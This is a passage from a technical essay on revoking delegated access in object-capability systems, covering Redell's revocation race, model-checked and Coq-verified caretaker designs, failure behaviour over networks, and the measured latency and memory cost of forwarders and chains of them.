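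The objection was still being made in 2015, when Nico Williams wrote that access control lists can be audited, while auditing capability tokens means inspecting the running state of entire systems. Arcieri (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that Williams was imagining a system without confinement or revocation. That reply is incomplete because neither mechanism produces a list of who holds a capability, although confinement limits who could have received one and revocation can cut off holders whose names nobody knows.

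An officer who only wants to stop the damage may not need to know who caused it, and can have Alice turn off every forwarder to Carol and start again. Finding out who did requires records kept beforehand. Alice can note that she made a forwarder for Bob, and Bob can note that he made one for Ted, but a dishonest Bob won't. Tokens make this easier, because the exchange point has a table of all the delegations it has made. Certificates fall in between, because Bob can sign one for Ted without telling anybody, and Carol learns of it only when Ted presents it.

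Miller and colleagues cite Karger's thesis as an example of researchers adding access checks to capability systems to fix problems that don't exist. The criticism is fair if the problem is revocation, which Redell had already solved without such checks, but the officer's problem is real, and forwarders make it worse.

### Choosing before there is a reason

Alice also has to decide whether the grant will be revocable when she makes it. Redell advised grantors to make a grant revocable whenever they do not fully trust the recipient.

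The rule is sensible because an unnecessary forwarder takes only some time and memory, while Alice can't add a missing one later. But the rule depends on her opinion of Bob when she makes the grant, so it doesn't protect her if she trusts him completely and turns out to be wrong. The people she trusts most are also likely to have the most access. To cover them, she would have to make every grant revocable, which raises the question of how much time and memory that would take.

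In a reply to Karp's *We have to be careful about our terms* (2025), Miller bases his advice on what Alice wants to give rather than whom she trusts. She should delegate permission, meaning a direct reference, when that is possible and she wants to pass on her rights undiminished. Otherwise, she should delegate authority. Elsewhere he calls revocation "temporal attenuation", a limit on how long a grant lasts. Together, these remarks imply that Alice should use a forwarder whenever she might want to end the access, even if she trusts Bob completely today. This covers more cases than Redell's rule.

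Programmers have a practical reason to neglect either rule. In the 2026 thread on delegation that Karp started, Chris Hibbert wrote that in the several capability systems he had used, restricting a grant was trivial but making it revocable took work. The programmer has to write a wrapper that returns two objects and give each party the right one. In a strictly typed language, the wrapper may also need the cooperation of whoever wrote the target. Hibbert called this a hassle unless the library provides it all.

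User interfaces can remove the need to remember Redell's rule. In another thread that Karp started in 2026, Miller says that interfaces built on capabilities usually make delegation revocable by default and let the user revoke one grant without affecting others. He names the desktop CapDesk and the Familiar, an interface that Endo's developers are working on. A person who shares a file through such an interface follows Redell's rule, and goes beyond it, even if they don't know the rule.

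Bob may prefer a grant that Alice can't withdraw. Matt Rice compared this to an irrevocable trust, where the owner permanently gives up control of money and gains something in return, such as lower taxes. A system that makes everything revocable would need exceptions for such cases. Bob would also have trouble confirming that a grant was irrevocable. Karp suggested that he compare his reference with Carol's, which works only if he already has a reference he knows is hers. A certificate could include a promise that nobody will revoke it, but Miller asked how Bob would know that it wasn't a certificate for a caretaker.

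Rice assumed that the parties settle questions of revocation when they delegate. Karp replied that not all capability systems require this, which was one reason he liked certificates. Alice can sign a certificate for Bob without planning for revocation, then tell Carol a year later to refuse it. Karger's lists allow the same delay. In both designs, though, whoever builds Carol must decide from the start to include the check. If the builder leaves it out, Alice must again decide about revocation before she delegates.

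Rice also doubted that one built-in mechanism could suit every application. He worried that people who believe revocation is taken care of will discover its limits only when they need it, for example when the network is down. Karp agreed that each application needs its own rules about when to revoke, but he still wanted revocation on his working group's list of requirements. He asked whether leaving it out would lead some readers to believe "the 1980s criticism that you can't revoke a capability".

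## Calls in progress, races and lost connections

Suppose Alice uses her revoke switch while a call from Bob is still on its way to Carol. Alice may only want the forwarder to refuse new calls, or she may want nothing more to happen to Carol on Bob's behalf, which is harder to guarantee. Redell's first goal was for revocation to take effect immediately, and he noticed that changing the entry in his central table was not always enough.

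### Redell's race

Removing a privilege stops Bob only if some program checks the privilege afterwards. In Redell's example, Carol is an object of a type that programmers have added to the system. Other programs can use her only through the code that implements the type, which he calls a layer. Alice and Bob run at the same time, and nobody can assume anything about which of them runs faster. Events may then happen in this order:

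1. Bob asks the layer to modify Carol.
2. The layer checks that Bob has the privilege, and he does.
3. Alice revokes the privilege.
4. Alice examines Carol and finds her unchanged.
5. The layer makes the modification it approved at step 2.
6. Alice examines Carol again and finds that she has changed.

This is a race, an error that appears only when two activities overlap in an unlucky order. The check and the modification should happen as one unit, but Alice's revocation falls between them. The operating system could delay revocation until no layer was between the two steps. Redell thought synchronising the core of the system with the layers above it was "fraught with difficulties", and changed the layer instead. The layer must first lock every part of Carol it will touch, then check Bob's privilege, make the change and release the lock.

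Alice can still revoke the privilege just after the check, but her request to examine Carol also needs the lock, so it waits until Bob's modification is complete. At step 4 she therefore sees Carol already modified, exactly as if Bob had finished just before she revoked his access. If she revokes before the layer makes its check, the layer refuses Bob. Redell concludes that a properly written program, one that doesn't depend on timing, cannot detect that an access took place slightly after it was revoked, though it could notice the delay itself.

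Many layers would need the lock anyway to stop two programs from changing an object at once, so often the only new requirement is to check privileges while holding it. Some systems instead check privileges once, as part of the call to the layer. Redell says such early checks are not very useful when privileges are revocable.

His argument covers only what Alice learns through Carol. Suppose Carol is a mail account and Bob's call sends a message to Dan. Alice revokes Bob's access and then phones Dan, who has received nothing. A second later the message arrives. Alice can tell that it went out late because the lock on the account did not stop her from asking Dan. To be sure that nothing more will happen, she can follow the revocation with a harmless request that needs the same lock. Once she gets an answer, any call that had already passed the check has finished.

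### Model checkers find the race again

A caretaker can have the same fault if it checks whether access is on and then forwards the call as a separate step. Murray tested for this in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* (2008) using FDR, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a small system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule.

Murray modelled a revocable membrane as three objects: the membrane, an object holding a true-or-false value, and a revoker that changes the value to false. The objects around them could do anything the system allowed, including passing on any reference they held. He built one version for a single-threaded programming language, in which only one object is active at a time, and another for an operating system such as seL4, where every object is a process and all of them run at once. The rule was that the membrane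 must never forward another call after the revoker had returned to its caller.

FDR found no violation in the language version but found an eight-message violation in the operating-system version. The membrane requested the value and received "true". The revoker then changed the value to false and reported success before the membrane forwarded the call. The membrane's other function, keeping references wrapped, worked in both versions.

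Three years later Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, rebuilt the analysis with a different model checker, Murϕ (pronounced "Murphi"). Their caretaker also has three objects:

- The *enable slot* stores whether access is on.
- Alice holds the *gate*, which flips the value in the slot when she sends it the message `toggle`.
- Bob holds the *forwarder*, which asks the slot for its value each time he calls and passes the call to Carol only if the answer is true.

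The model has a clock that advances whenever an object sends a message. Each message *m* carries the time τ(*m*) at which its sender sent it, and the slot *E* records the time τ(*E*) of its last change. The rule is that there must be no message *m* for which all of these hold:

sender(*m*) = forwarder, value(*E*) = false, τ(*E*) < τ(*m*)

In other words, the forwarder must send nothing after Alice has switched it off. Stefan and Mitchell imitated a sequential language by allowing only one message on the network at a time, and Murϕ found no violation. For a concurrent system, they allowed between two and four, and Murϕ produced this trace:

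1. Bob calls the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks the slot whether access is on.
3. The slot answers "true".
4. Alice sends `toggle` to the gate, which changes the slot to false.
5. Alice receives confirmation that the change is complete.
6. The forwarder, relying on the answer from step 3, calls Carol.

The slot's answer was correct when given but had gone out of date by the time the forwarder used it. Stefan and Mitchell also reproduced the trace in running code. They ran the target, gate and forwarder in three separate processes, using the part of E that sends messages between machines.

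### Delaying the revoke message

Stefan and Mitchell then tried a stricter rule without the clock, under which the forwarder may have no message on the network while the slot is false. Murϕ found a second weakness, which Murray's analysis had not:

1. Alice sends `toggle`, but the message is slow to arrive.
2. Bob calls the forwarder.
3. The forwarder asks the slot whether access is on.
4. The slot still answers "true".
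5. The slot changes to false and Alice gets her confirmation, while the forwarder's call goes to Carol.

Alice acted before Bob did, but he still got through. Bob can exploit this if he can delay her message, for example by flooding the network or interfering with how the operating system schedules processor time. Stefan and Mitchell call this a denial-of-service attack because Bob denies Alice the use of her switch.

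Under the stricter rule, a call that the forwarder sent before the change is still a violation if it arrives afterward. Nobody can entirely prevent such overlaps when the switch, the forwarder and the target are on different machines. But a delay that Bob can prolong is worse than an ordinary one, because he can keep using Carol for as long as he holds up Alice's message.

### Keeping the flag and the forwarding together

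Stefan and Mitchell repaired the first fault by moving the flag into the object that calls Carol. In the faulty version, the forwarder does roughly this:

```
match [verb, args] {
    def answer := slot <- isEnabled()
    when (answer) -> {
        if (answer) { E.call(target, verb, args) }
    }
}
```

The arrow `<-` sends a message without waiting, and the `when` block runs once the answer has come back. Other messages, including Alice's, can reach the slot in between. In the repaired version, Bob's forwarder makes no decision. It sends his whole request to a *forwarding gate*, which holds the flag and has these two methods:

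```
to toggle() { enabled := !enabled }
to forward(verb, args) {
    if (enabled) { E.call(target, verb, args) }
}
```

The forwarding gate handles one message at a time. If it handles Alice's `toggle` before `forward`, Bob's call fails. If it handles `toggle` after `forward`, the call has already gone to Carol. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of this design and found no violation of the original rule.

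Bob can still delay Alice's message. To prevent this, Stefan and Mitchell combine Alice and the forwarding gate into one object, so that no message has to travel between her decision and the flag. In practice, the forwarder runs inside Alice's own program.

Neither attack on the forwarder works in the full E language when the caretaker's parts are in the same *vat*, a group of objects that share a single thread. An ordinary local call between objects in a vat finishes before the vat takes the next message from its queue, so nothing else can run between the flag check and the call to Carol. In Miller and Shapiro's caretaker, looking up `target` is itself the check.

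Even a search of nearly fourteen million states covers only one small system. Neither model includes the creation of new objects. Stefan and Mitchell start each search with a few objects already connected, and Murray represents a membrane and all the wrappers it would create as one object. Murray's model also leaves out recursive calls into the objects that enforce security. Murray's doctoral thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), develops the method at greater length.

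Stefan and Mitchell's model also makes every caller wait for an answer before doing anything else. A real forwarder that sends Bob's request to another machine usually carries on with other work, so it may confirm Alice's revocation while the request is still travelling to Carol. This doesn't break the rule, because the forwarder sent nothing after the change, but Carol receives the request after the forwarder has told Alice that access is off.

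### Calls that stop halfway

JavaScript normally runs one piece of code at a time, like a vat in E, but an `async` function can pause. When it reaches the word `await`, other code runs until the awaited result is ready. A programmer can recreate the race by putting an `await` in the wrong place:

```js
async function forward(name, args) {
  if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
  await writeLog(name);          // Alice may revoke here
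  return target[name](...args);
}
```

If Alice sets `enabled` to false while the forwarder is writing to its log, the call still goes through. Moving the check below the `await` solves the problem. A switch that sets `target` to `null` also solves it, because the last line then has nothing to call.

Carol's own methods can pause too, and revocation may then interrupt them. Here she keeps two balances and moves money between them:

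```js
const carol = {
  savings: 100,
  current: 0,
  async move(n) {
    this.savings -= n;
    await bankApproval(n);       // any slow request
    this.current += n;
  },
};

const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});
const result = proxy.move(30);
revoke();
await result;                    // TypeError
```

Bob calls `move` through the proxy, so inside the method `this` is the proxy. The first line takes 30 from savings. The method then pauses for the bank's approval, and Alice revokes the proxy while it waits. When the approval arrives, the method resumes and tries to read `this.current`, but reading a property of a revoked proxy throws an error. Carol is left with 70 in savings and nothing in the current account, so 30 is missing.

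Bob's access ended promptly, but Alice's own data was damaged. Programmers who write `move` may not expect `this` to stop working between two lines. They can check for an error from the bank and put the money back, but the repair must not use `this`, which would fail too.

The `makeCaretaker` function described earlier avoids the problem because it calls each method on Carol herself. The transfer finishes after the revocation, with 70 in one account and 30 in the other. Bob learns that the transfer succeeded because he already holds the promise for the result. This matches Redell's view of a call that has already passed its check.

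Letting a call finish is usually better if the call takes only a few seconds. If Bob has started a job that will run all night, Alice may want to stop it sooner. Carol then needs her own way to cancel work, which she uses only where stopping is safe. In this example, she could stop before taking money from savings, but not between the withdrawal and the deposit.

### When Alice cannot reach the forwarder

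In Murray's model, sending and receiving a message are a single event, so no message can be lost. On a real network, Alice's revoke message may never arrive. Miller considers a case in which Alice, Bob and Carol are on separate machines and Alice has to choose where to put the caretaker.

If Alice keeps the caretaker on her own machine, she can always switch it off, but every request from Bob to Carol has to pass through that machine. She can instead ask Carol's machine to run the caretaker. Alice already relies on Carol's machine to keep Bob from reaching Carol without permission, so Miller argues that she can rely on it for this too. Bob's requests then go directly to Carol's machine, but Alice has to send a message across the network to revoke his access. If the connection fails before that message arrives, the caretaker keeps forwarding Bob's requests.

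Most lost messages in a capability system do no harm to security. If Bob's request to Carol or a message giving him a new capability is lost, he has less access than intended. But if a revoke message is lost, he keeps access that he was no longer supposed to have, which Miller describes as a case that "fails unsafe".

His remedy is the dead man's switch mentioned earlier, which takes its name from the control on a train that stops it if the driver lets go. When E's network protocol, Pluribus, decides that two machines have lost contact, it notifies the objects that the missing machine was using. Alice's gate on Carol's machine can respond by switching itself off:

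```
to reactToLostClient(problem) { enabled := false }
```

Pluribus waits for a fixed timeout before it gives up on a connection. If contact breaks at time *c* and the timeout is *T*, Bob's access ends at about *c* + *T*. Suppose Alice tries to revoke it at time *r*, after the break. Bob's unwanted access then lasts for

*c* + *T* − *r* ≤ *T*

So with a two-minute timeout, he keeps access for at most about two minutes longer than she wanted. When the network recovers, Alice can reach the gate again and decide whether to switch his access back on.

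The table compares the three arrangements while Alice is cut off from the other two machines.

| Where the caretaker runs | Can Alice end Bob's access? | What happens to Bob's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's machine | Yes, at once | They fail, because they can't reach the caretaker |
| Carol's machine, ordinary switch | No | They continue |
| Carol's machine, dead man's switch | No, but it ends after the timeout | They continue until the timeout, then fail |

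Engineers say the second arrangement fails open and the other two fail closed. Failing closed protects Carol, but an honest Bob loses his access whenever Alice's connection drops for long enough, even if she didn't want to revoke it. Anyone who can disrupt her connection can also cut him off. A shorter timeout reduces the risk from a dishonest Bob but makes accidental cut-offs more common. Alice might accept them for a program that can spend her money, but not for one that watches her house for fires.

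In the 2026 mailing-list thread on delegation, Matt Rice proposed making this the normal way to revoke access. Alice would have to contact the forwarder every hour, say, to renew Bob's access, and she would revoke it by stopping. The forwarder would check the clock or the state of the connection when a call from Bob arrived. This also limits the delaying attack that Stefan and Mitchell found. Bob can delay a revoke message by flooding the network, but flooding does not renew his access, so he still loses it when the hour runs out. Miller's version gives less protection if Bob floods the machine that runs the caretaker, because the notice of lost contact is also a message to the gate and may wait behind Bob's messages.

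Karp replied that a timeout was a good idea but not enough, because Alice might want to end Bob's access without going offline, or before the hour was up. Rice answered that she could still send an ordinary `disable` message. Karp then argued that the timeout was only a backup for that message. On either view, Alice needs both the `disable` message, for when the network works, and the timeout, for when it doesn't.

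She also needs a switch that is safe to use twice. If she sends a revoke message and hears nothing, she can't tell whether the message or the reply was lost. With a `disable` method, she can safely send the message again. With the `toggle` method in Stefan and Mitchell's gate, a second message would turn Bob's access back on if the first had arrived.

### Proofs of the caretaker

Model checkers search small systems, but a mathematical proof can cover any number of calls and any program Bob might write. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) proved a caretaker correct in a small language with functions, mutable memory and concurrent threads. They checked the proof in Coq, a program that verifies each step. An earlier model by Devriese and colleagues covered particular examples of capability code but did not give a general specification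 of what a pattern such as the caretaker guarantees.

Their caretaker has a flag and a lock, and works like this:

```
when Bob calls f(x):   take the lock
                       if the flag is off, stop here
                       run f(x)
                       release the lock

when Alice disables:   take the lock
                       turn the flag off
                       release the lock
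```

The lock covers both the check, as Redell advised, and the call itself, so Alice can't turn the flag off until any call in progress has finished. When `disable` returns, no call is in progress and none can start. This is a stronger guarantee than either model-checking study tested for.

The proof states the guarantee in terms of an invariant *R*, a fact about memory that must be true whenever Bob has access. Simplified, the two rules for the switch are:

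{ disabled and *R* } enable { enabled }

{ enabled } disable { disabled and *R* }

The condition on the left must hold before the operation, and the one on the right holds afterwards. To enable the caretaker, Alice's code has to establish *R* and give up control of the memory it describes. When Alice's code disables the caretaker, it gets that control back, with *R* still true. It may then break *R* for a while, as long as it restores *R* before giving Bob access again.

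In one example, a memory cell must always appear to contain an even number. Bob can read and write the cell through the caretaker, which refuses odd numbers. Alice's code disables the caretaker, stores 1 in the cell, then stores 0 and enables the caretaker again. Swasey and colleagues prove that Bob never reads an odd number, whatever he does and however the threads overlap. If the six-step race were possible, he could read the 1.

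Before wrapping a function *f* in the caretaker, the programmer has to prove that, for any input Bob could supply, *f* leaves *R* true when it finishes and returns a result that is safe to share with untrusted code. The requirement on the result rules out the leaks through returned objects described earlier.

Bob's code needs no proof. Under the theorem that Swasey and colleagues call robust safety, no untrusted program can make a check inside the verified code fail. The theorem assumes that the language prevents Bob from inventing references to memory. It also assumes that his program contains none of the assertion statements that the verified code uses for its checks, because he could write one that was false.

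The proof does not show that every call will finish. If *f* runs forever, it keeps the lock, and Alice's `disable` waits forever too. Bob may be able to cause this if *f* accepts a function from him and calls it. The lock also makes calls run one at a time, even calls to different functions, if the same caretaker wraps them. It therefore gives Alice certainty about calls in progress, but it reduces speed and, in the worst case, prevents her from revoking access at all. If the forwarder doesn't wait for Carol's answer, Alice can always switch it off promptly but may not know what is still running.

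In this language, a call to a disabled function gets stuck instead of returning an error. Swasey and colleagues also offer a shorter version without a flag, in which Alice disables the caretaker by taking the lock and enables it by releasing the lock. Bob's calls wait while she holds the lock.

Later researchers have developed other logics for proving facts about capability programs. *Reasoning about External Calls* lists three from 2022 and 2023 alongside the work of Swasey and colleagues. It says these logics were designed mainly for object-based languages, and develops its own for languages with classes. It repeats an earlier caution that object capabilities make secure programs possible but don't guarantee that any particular program is secure.

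Swasey and colleagues verified one caretaker, written in their own small language, where all threads share one memory and can always reach the lock. Their result does not cover a forwarder that pauses at an `await`, a switch on the far side of a broken connection, or `Proxy.revocable`.

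## The cost of a forwarder and of a chain of them

If Alice made every doubtful grant revocable, as Redell advised, she would soon have many forwarders. Each takes time on every call and memory for as long as it exists, and somebody has to remove it afterwards. It also adds a point of failure, and it doesn't compare as equal to the object behind it. The time per call depends mainly on whether the forwarder runs in the same program as Carol, in another process or on another machine.

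### Time per call

Inside a JavaScript program, a forwarder adds some tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to a property read. *property access*, a small speed test on the website MeasureThat.net, compares reading a property directly with reading it through a proxy whose `get` trap only forwards. One user's run in Edge 148 on Windows, a 2026 browser, gave 103.3 million direct reads per second and 20.7 million through the proxy. A direct read therefore took about 9.7 nanoseconds and a forwarded one about 48.3, a difference of about 39 milliseconds over a million reads.

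The same test includes two hand-written getters, functions that fetch the property when a program reads it. They do nearly the same thing, but one took 23 nanoseconds and the other was as fast as a direct read. Times this short depend heavily on what the browser can optimise.

*Proxy JS Get Benchmark* reports a run in Firefox 148 on a Mac in which a direct read took about 1 nanosecond, a read through a proxy with an empty handler took 5, and a read through a proxy with a `get` trap took 18. Firefox may have skipped the direct read, because the test discards the result. Neither test calls a method or gives a margin of error. The `makeCaretaker` function described earlier creates a new function each time Bob reads a method, so it is probably slower than these figures suggest.

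In 2017 the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, reported that proxy performance had improved by 27% to 438% in tests where the handler had the relevant trap, but that proxies had become up to 23% slower where it did not.

A forwarder in its own process adds a call and a reply between processes. seL4's *Performance*, generated on 17 November 2026, lists 741 processor cycles for the call and 597 for the reply on a 3.4 GHz Intel i7-6700, without the usual protection against the Meltdown processor flaw. Together they take 0.39 microseconds (millionths of a second), about ten times what the proxy added in Edge. On a 1.5 GHz RISC-V board they take about 1 microsecond. L4Re's *Performance Overview* covers another small kernel. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a message between two address spaces takes 384 cycles, and one between threads in the same address space takes 247. Putting the forwarder in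 Carol's address space would therefore cut the time for each message between them by about a third, but the hardware would no longer protect them from each other's mistakes.

The designers of these kernels worked hard to make such calls fast. On Android, *TREBLE* (2024) reports an average of 66.7 microseconds for a four-byte message and its reply through HwBinder, one of the system's mechanisms for calls between processes. The time stays about the same for messages up to 4 KB, then rises because the system has to copy more data.

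Copying also limits how much one forwarder can handle. In *MMCaps*, Gollenstede, Tempel and colleagues (2026) measured a broker process that passed messages between 64 clients on a 64-core AMD server running Linux, with up to 64 messages per client in progress at once. Using pipes, a standard Linux channel between processes, the broker forwarded about 212,000 messages a second at 4 KiB each, but only 819 at 2 MiB each. Their design, which moves a page of memory from one process to another instead of copying it, was up to 221% faster than pipes for 4 KiB messages. Clients who all reach Carol through one forwarder may have to queue for it even when a single call is fast.

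On a network, distance usually adds more delay than the forwarder's own work. *Fast Userspace Networking for the Rest of Us* (2025) measured a median latency of 27 microseconds for 64-byte messages between cloud machines, using software designed for speed. Linux's ordinary TCP took 2.6 times as long, about 70 microseconds. The fast software runs in a helper process on the same machine as the application, and each one-way crossing to it takes about 0.25 microseconds. A relay on the same machine as Carol therefore adds much less delay than one on another machine, even a nearby one.

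AI programs often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and recent measurements of calls to such tools cover slower connections. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median of 0.39 milliseconds over 100 HTTP calls within one machine. It estimates 30.4 milliseconds for a server elsewhere in the same region, and 62.4 if the call also passes through a proxy. Both estimates add an assumed network delay to the local measurement, and that delay is hundreds of times what the cloud test measured. An extra 32 milliseconds for a proxy is plausible between ordinary sites but far too high for two machines in one data centre.

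*Cartograph* (2026) measured the delay added by a tool gateway, a program that sits between AI agents and their tools. In ten trials on a single machine, the gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8% of the call time. The percentage is low because each call also included about 650 milliseconds to start a Python program and set up a connection. If the connection stayed open, the same 5 milliseconds could be most of the time taken by a quick call.

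A forwarder may also do more than check a flag. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) timed a permission check at a cloud service and found a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding the caller's network delay. Checking on the local machine took longer, 174 milliseconds, because the software started a separate Python process. The local check in *aiAuthZ* (2026) took only 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds, even with two encrypted database writes. So a local check can still be slow if the program that performs it is slow to start.

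*GatewayBench* (2026) timed whole tool calls, including the tool's own work. Calls averaged about 0.6 seconds through gateways that only forwarded them. Calls through the Enkrypt gateway, which returned long lists of servers and tools each time, took 2.6 to 5.4 seconds with the model GPT-5.4, depending on the number of tools. Most of that time is unrelated to revocation.

### Memory and dead forwarders

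A caretaker in E needs two small objects and a shared variable. The language reclaims their memory when nothing refers to them any more. If Bob keeps his reference after Alice revokes it, he keeps only an empty forwarder.

Redell's system needs one entry in its central table for each revoker box, with fields for an identifier, a type, the privileges and the contents. A locker box needs only one bit in the capability itself. Both are small, but Redell saw that a malicious program could fill the table by sealing one capability over and over. At one box per millisecond, filling a table of a million words would take a few minutes (250 seconds for 250,000 entries, if each field takes one word). Limits on other resources wouldn't stop this, because a new box uses none of them. He therefore charged each entry to an account with a limit, set high enough that no reasonable program would reach it.

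Revoking access leaves dead entries further down the tree. Suppose Alice revokes all of Bob's privileges and the system deletes his entry. The entry Bob made for Ted now points to nothing but still takes up space. When Ted next tries to use it, the system deletes it, which leaves the entries Ted made for others pointing to nothing. Entries that nobody uses again would stay forever, so Redell added a slow background process that tests each entry in turn and removes the dead ones.

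When a forwarder works over a network, Alice's service must keep a record of each token that still works. Once Alice revokes Bob's token, the service can delete its record, since it refuses unknown tokens. But if Bob throws away a working token, the service cannot detect this and must keep the record. Giving each token an expiry date limits how many of these unused records accumulate.

### Lost identity

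Suppose Bob keeps a list of the mail accounts he has sorted so that he doesn't sort one twice. Alice and Dan each give him a separate forwarder to the same account. The forwarders compare as different, so he sorts the account again.

*On the Proxy Identity Crisis* (2013) explains that JavaScript's `==` and `===` compare references, so an ordinary proxy never equals its target or another proxy for the same target. If Bob sends `mail2` back to Alice with a question about "this account", it won't equal `mail`, and she needs her own table to look up which account it stands for.

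A membrane can keep identity consistent for one holder. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (2016) describes an "identity preserving membrane", which never makes more than one proxy for the same target. If Bob asks for the invoices folder twice, he gets the same proxy both times, so his comparisons give the same results as they would without the membrane. The membrane keeps a table of the targets it has wrapped and checks it whenever an object passes through. The table can't make Alice's forwarders for Bob and Dan equal, because they must be separate objects if she wants to revoke them separately.

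*Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript* (2015) considers proxies that compare as equal to their targets. They would be safe in a revocable membrane, where Bob sees only proxies and Alice only originals. The membrane could then make a new wrapper each time instead of keeping a table, which would save the time spent on the table but use more memory. JavaScript's designers kept proxies distinct, partly because equality should behave consistently for all objects and a handler could break that consistency. Transparent proxies would also defeat the check Karp suggests, in which Bob looks for a forwarder by comparing his reference with one he knows is Carol's.

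Redell suggested an optional operation that would follow one capability back towards the original and report whether it reached a second, specified capability on the way. This would be more useful than testing whether the two are equal. Alice could use it to learn whether revoking one would disable the other, or to trace who had passed a capability on without permission.

### Adding up a chain

If Bob puts his own forwarder in front of Alice's before giving access to Ted, Ted's calls cross both. With *n* forwarders in a row, a call takes

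T = t₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where t₀ is the time without any forwarder and dᵢ is the delay added by forwarder *i*, including any extra trip to reach it and return. The table applies this to a chain of four, assuming that each adds the same delay. None of the tests measured an actual chain.

| Forwarder | Test conditions | One adds | Four add |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript proxy with a `get` trap | *property access*: Edge 148, Windows, one run | 39 ns | 155 ns |
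| Separate process on seL4 | seL4: November 2026, Intel i7-6700 | 0.39 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Separate process on Android | *TREBLE*: 2024, 4-byte message | 67 µs | 267 µs |
| Relay on another cloud machine | *Fast Userspace Networking for the Rest of Us*: 2025, Linux TCP, 64 bytes, network delay only | 70 µs | 281 µs |
| Tool gateway on the same machine | *Cartograph*: 2026, ten trials | 5 ms | 20 ms |
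| Relay at another site in the region | *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*: 2026, estimated | 32 ms | 128 ms |

A call also succeeds only if every forwarder on the way is working. If forwarder *i* is up for a fraction aᵢ of the time and they fail independently, all *n* are up for a fraction

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

If four relays fail independently and each is up 99.9% of the time, a chain of them is up 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for a single relay. Forwarders inside one program all stop when the program stops, so lengthening the chain there adds almost no risk.

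The number of forwarders grows much faster than the length of any one chain. Suppose Alice gives access to *b* holders, each of them passes it to *b* more, and this continues for *d* hops. With a separate forwarder for every grant, the number needed is

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1)

For b = 3 and d = 4, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 holders. About two thirds of them are at the bottom of the tree, with four forwarders between them and Carol. The average over all 120 is 3.55 forwarders, so most holders face nearly the full delay.

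If each grantor used one forwarder for all three of its recipients, the tree would need only 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 forwarders. This would save memory, but calls would take just as long because the chains would be the same length, and no grantor could cut off one recipient without cutting off the other two.

### Remembering where a chain leads

Redell's operating system can avoid following a chain on every use, because the boxes hold only information that the system itself interprets. The first time Ted uses his capability, the system follows the chain and stores the result in an associative memory, which is small, fast hardware that can be searched by content. The next time, the system finds the result there and skips the chain.

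Redell chose to store complete results in the fast memory, rather than individual table entries, because a chain of any length then takes up one slot and can't crowd out everything else. A complete result takes 50% more room than one entry, though, so storing results saves space only if chains average more than 1.5 entries. If the system finds the stored result on 95 of every 100 uses, a chain of four entries requires an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 lookups per use.

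His earlier link segments would have made such a cache difficult. The links were ordinary memory, so the hardware would have had to treat every store instruction as a possible change to a link.

Revocation makes stored results wrong. Suppose Alice removes Bob's write privilege while the fast memory still contains a result that lets Ted write through Bob's grant. Ted could keep writing until the system removed that result. The system can't easily find the results to remove, because the entries point towards Carol, not towards the holders. Redell considered adding pointers in the other direction but thought them complicated and fragile.

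When someone revokes access to an object, Redell's design removes every stored result for that object from the fast memory. If Alice revokes Bob's access to Carol, Dan's next call to Carol is slow too, but calls to other objects are unaffected. Emptying the whole fast memory at each revocation would also work well enough if revocations were rare. Removing every result for an object would be wasteful for the parameters that Redell's system revokes whenever a call returns, since the caller would keep losing the stored result for its own capability. Peter Bishop of M.I.T. suggested storing each chain's length with its result. A capability with a shorter chain than the revoked one can't be descended from it, so its result can stay.

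In 1988, Paul Karger suggested using a translation buffer, the part of a processor that stores where recently used memory addresses lead, to keep long chains of indirection from slowing a system down. Miller and colleagues quote his view that this would "make most references go quickly", and they credit KeyKOS and EROS with the technique. KeyKOS was a capability operating system whose kernel kept capabilities separate from ordinary data. University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) describes EROS, a pure capability system, as a redesign of KeyKOS. According to *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*, EROS keeps all its objects in one persistent store. The university's lecture notes also mention that EROS can insert forwarding objects so that somebody can revoke access later.

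All these systems can skip a forwarder because its exact behavior is known in advance. They can't skip one that is an ordinary program, such as a web service that logs each request and refuses some. Its response to Ted's last call doesn't show how it would handle his next one, so it has to run every time.

### Shortening the route

On a network, removing machines from a chain can make it faster. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are on separate machines, and Alice sends Bob a direct reference to Carol. A simple protocol would relay Bob's calls through Alice's machine, because his own has no connection to Carol's yet. More advanced capability protocols, including E's, instead have Alice's machine help the other two connect directly. Bob's calls then go straight to Carol, and they still work if Alice's machine goes down.

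A caretaker on Alice's machine is also a relay, but the protocol must not remove it. If it did, Bob would have a direct reference to Carol, and Alice's switch could not revoke his access. The protocol therefore treats the caretaker as the object Bob has a reference to. It removes any relays between Bob and the caretaker, and the caretaker still forwards Bob's messages to Carol.

If Bob then passes the reference to Ted, the protocol connects Ted's machine directly to Alice's. Nobody loses anything by leaving out Bob's machine, since he has no revocation switch there. But if Bob adds a caretaker on his own machine so that he can cut Ted off, Ted's calls must cross three network links instead of one, going to Bob's machine, then Alice's, then Carol's.

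Route shortening can also let Bob bypass a caretaker that isn't a membrane. When Carol returns a folder, the caretaker passes it to Bob unwrapped, and the protocol connects Bob's machine directly to the folder on Carol's. His calls to the folder become faster, but Alice's switch no longer affects them.

If Carol's machine runs the caretaker, as Miller suggested, Alice can keep the route short and still revoke access. Other holders can ask for caretakers on the same machine, so a long chain of grants doesn't require a long route.

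### Three places to put the forwarders

Suppose Alice gives Bob access, and he passes it to Ted, who passes it to Dan, who passes it to Fay, for a total of four hops. The five programs are on separate machines, and Carol is on a sixth, which belongs to her host.

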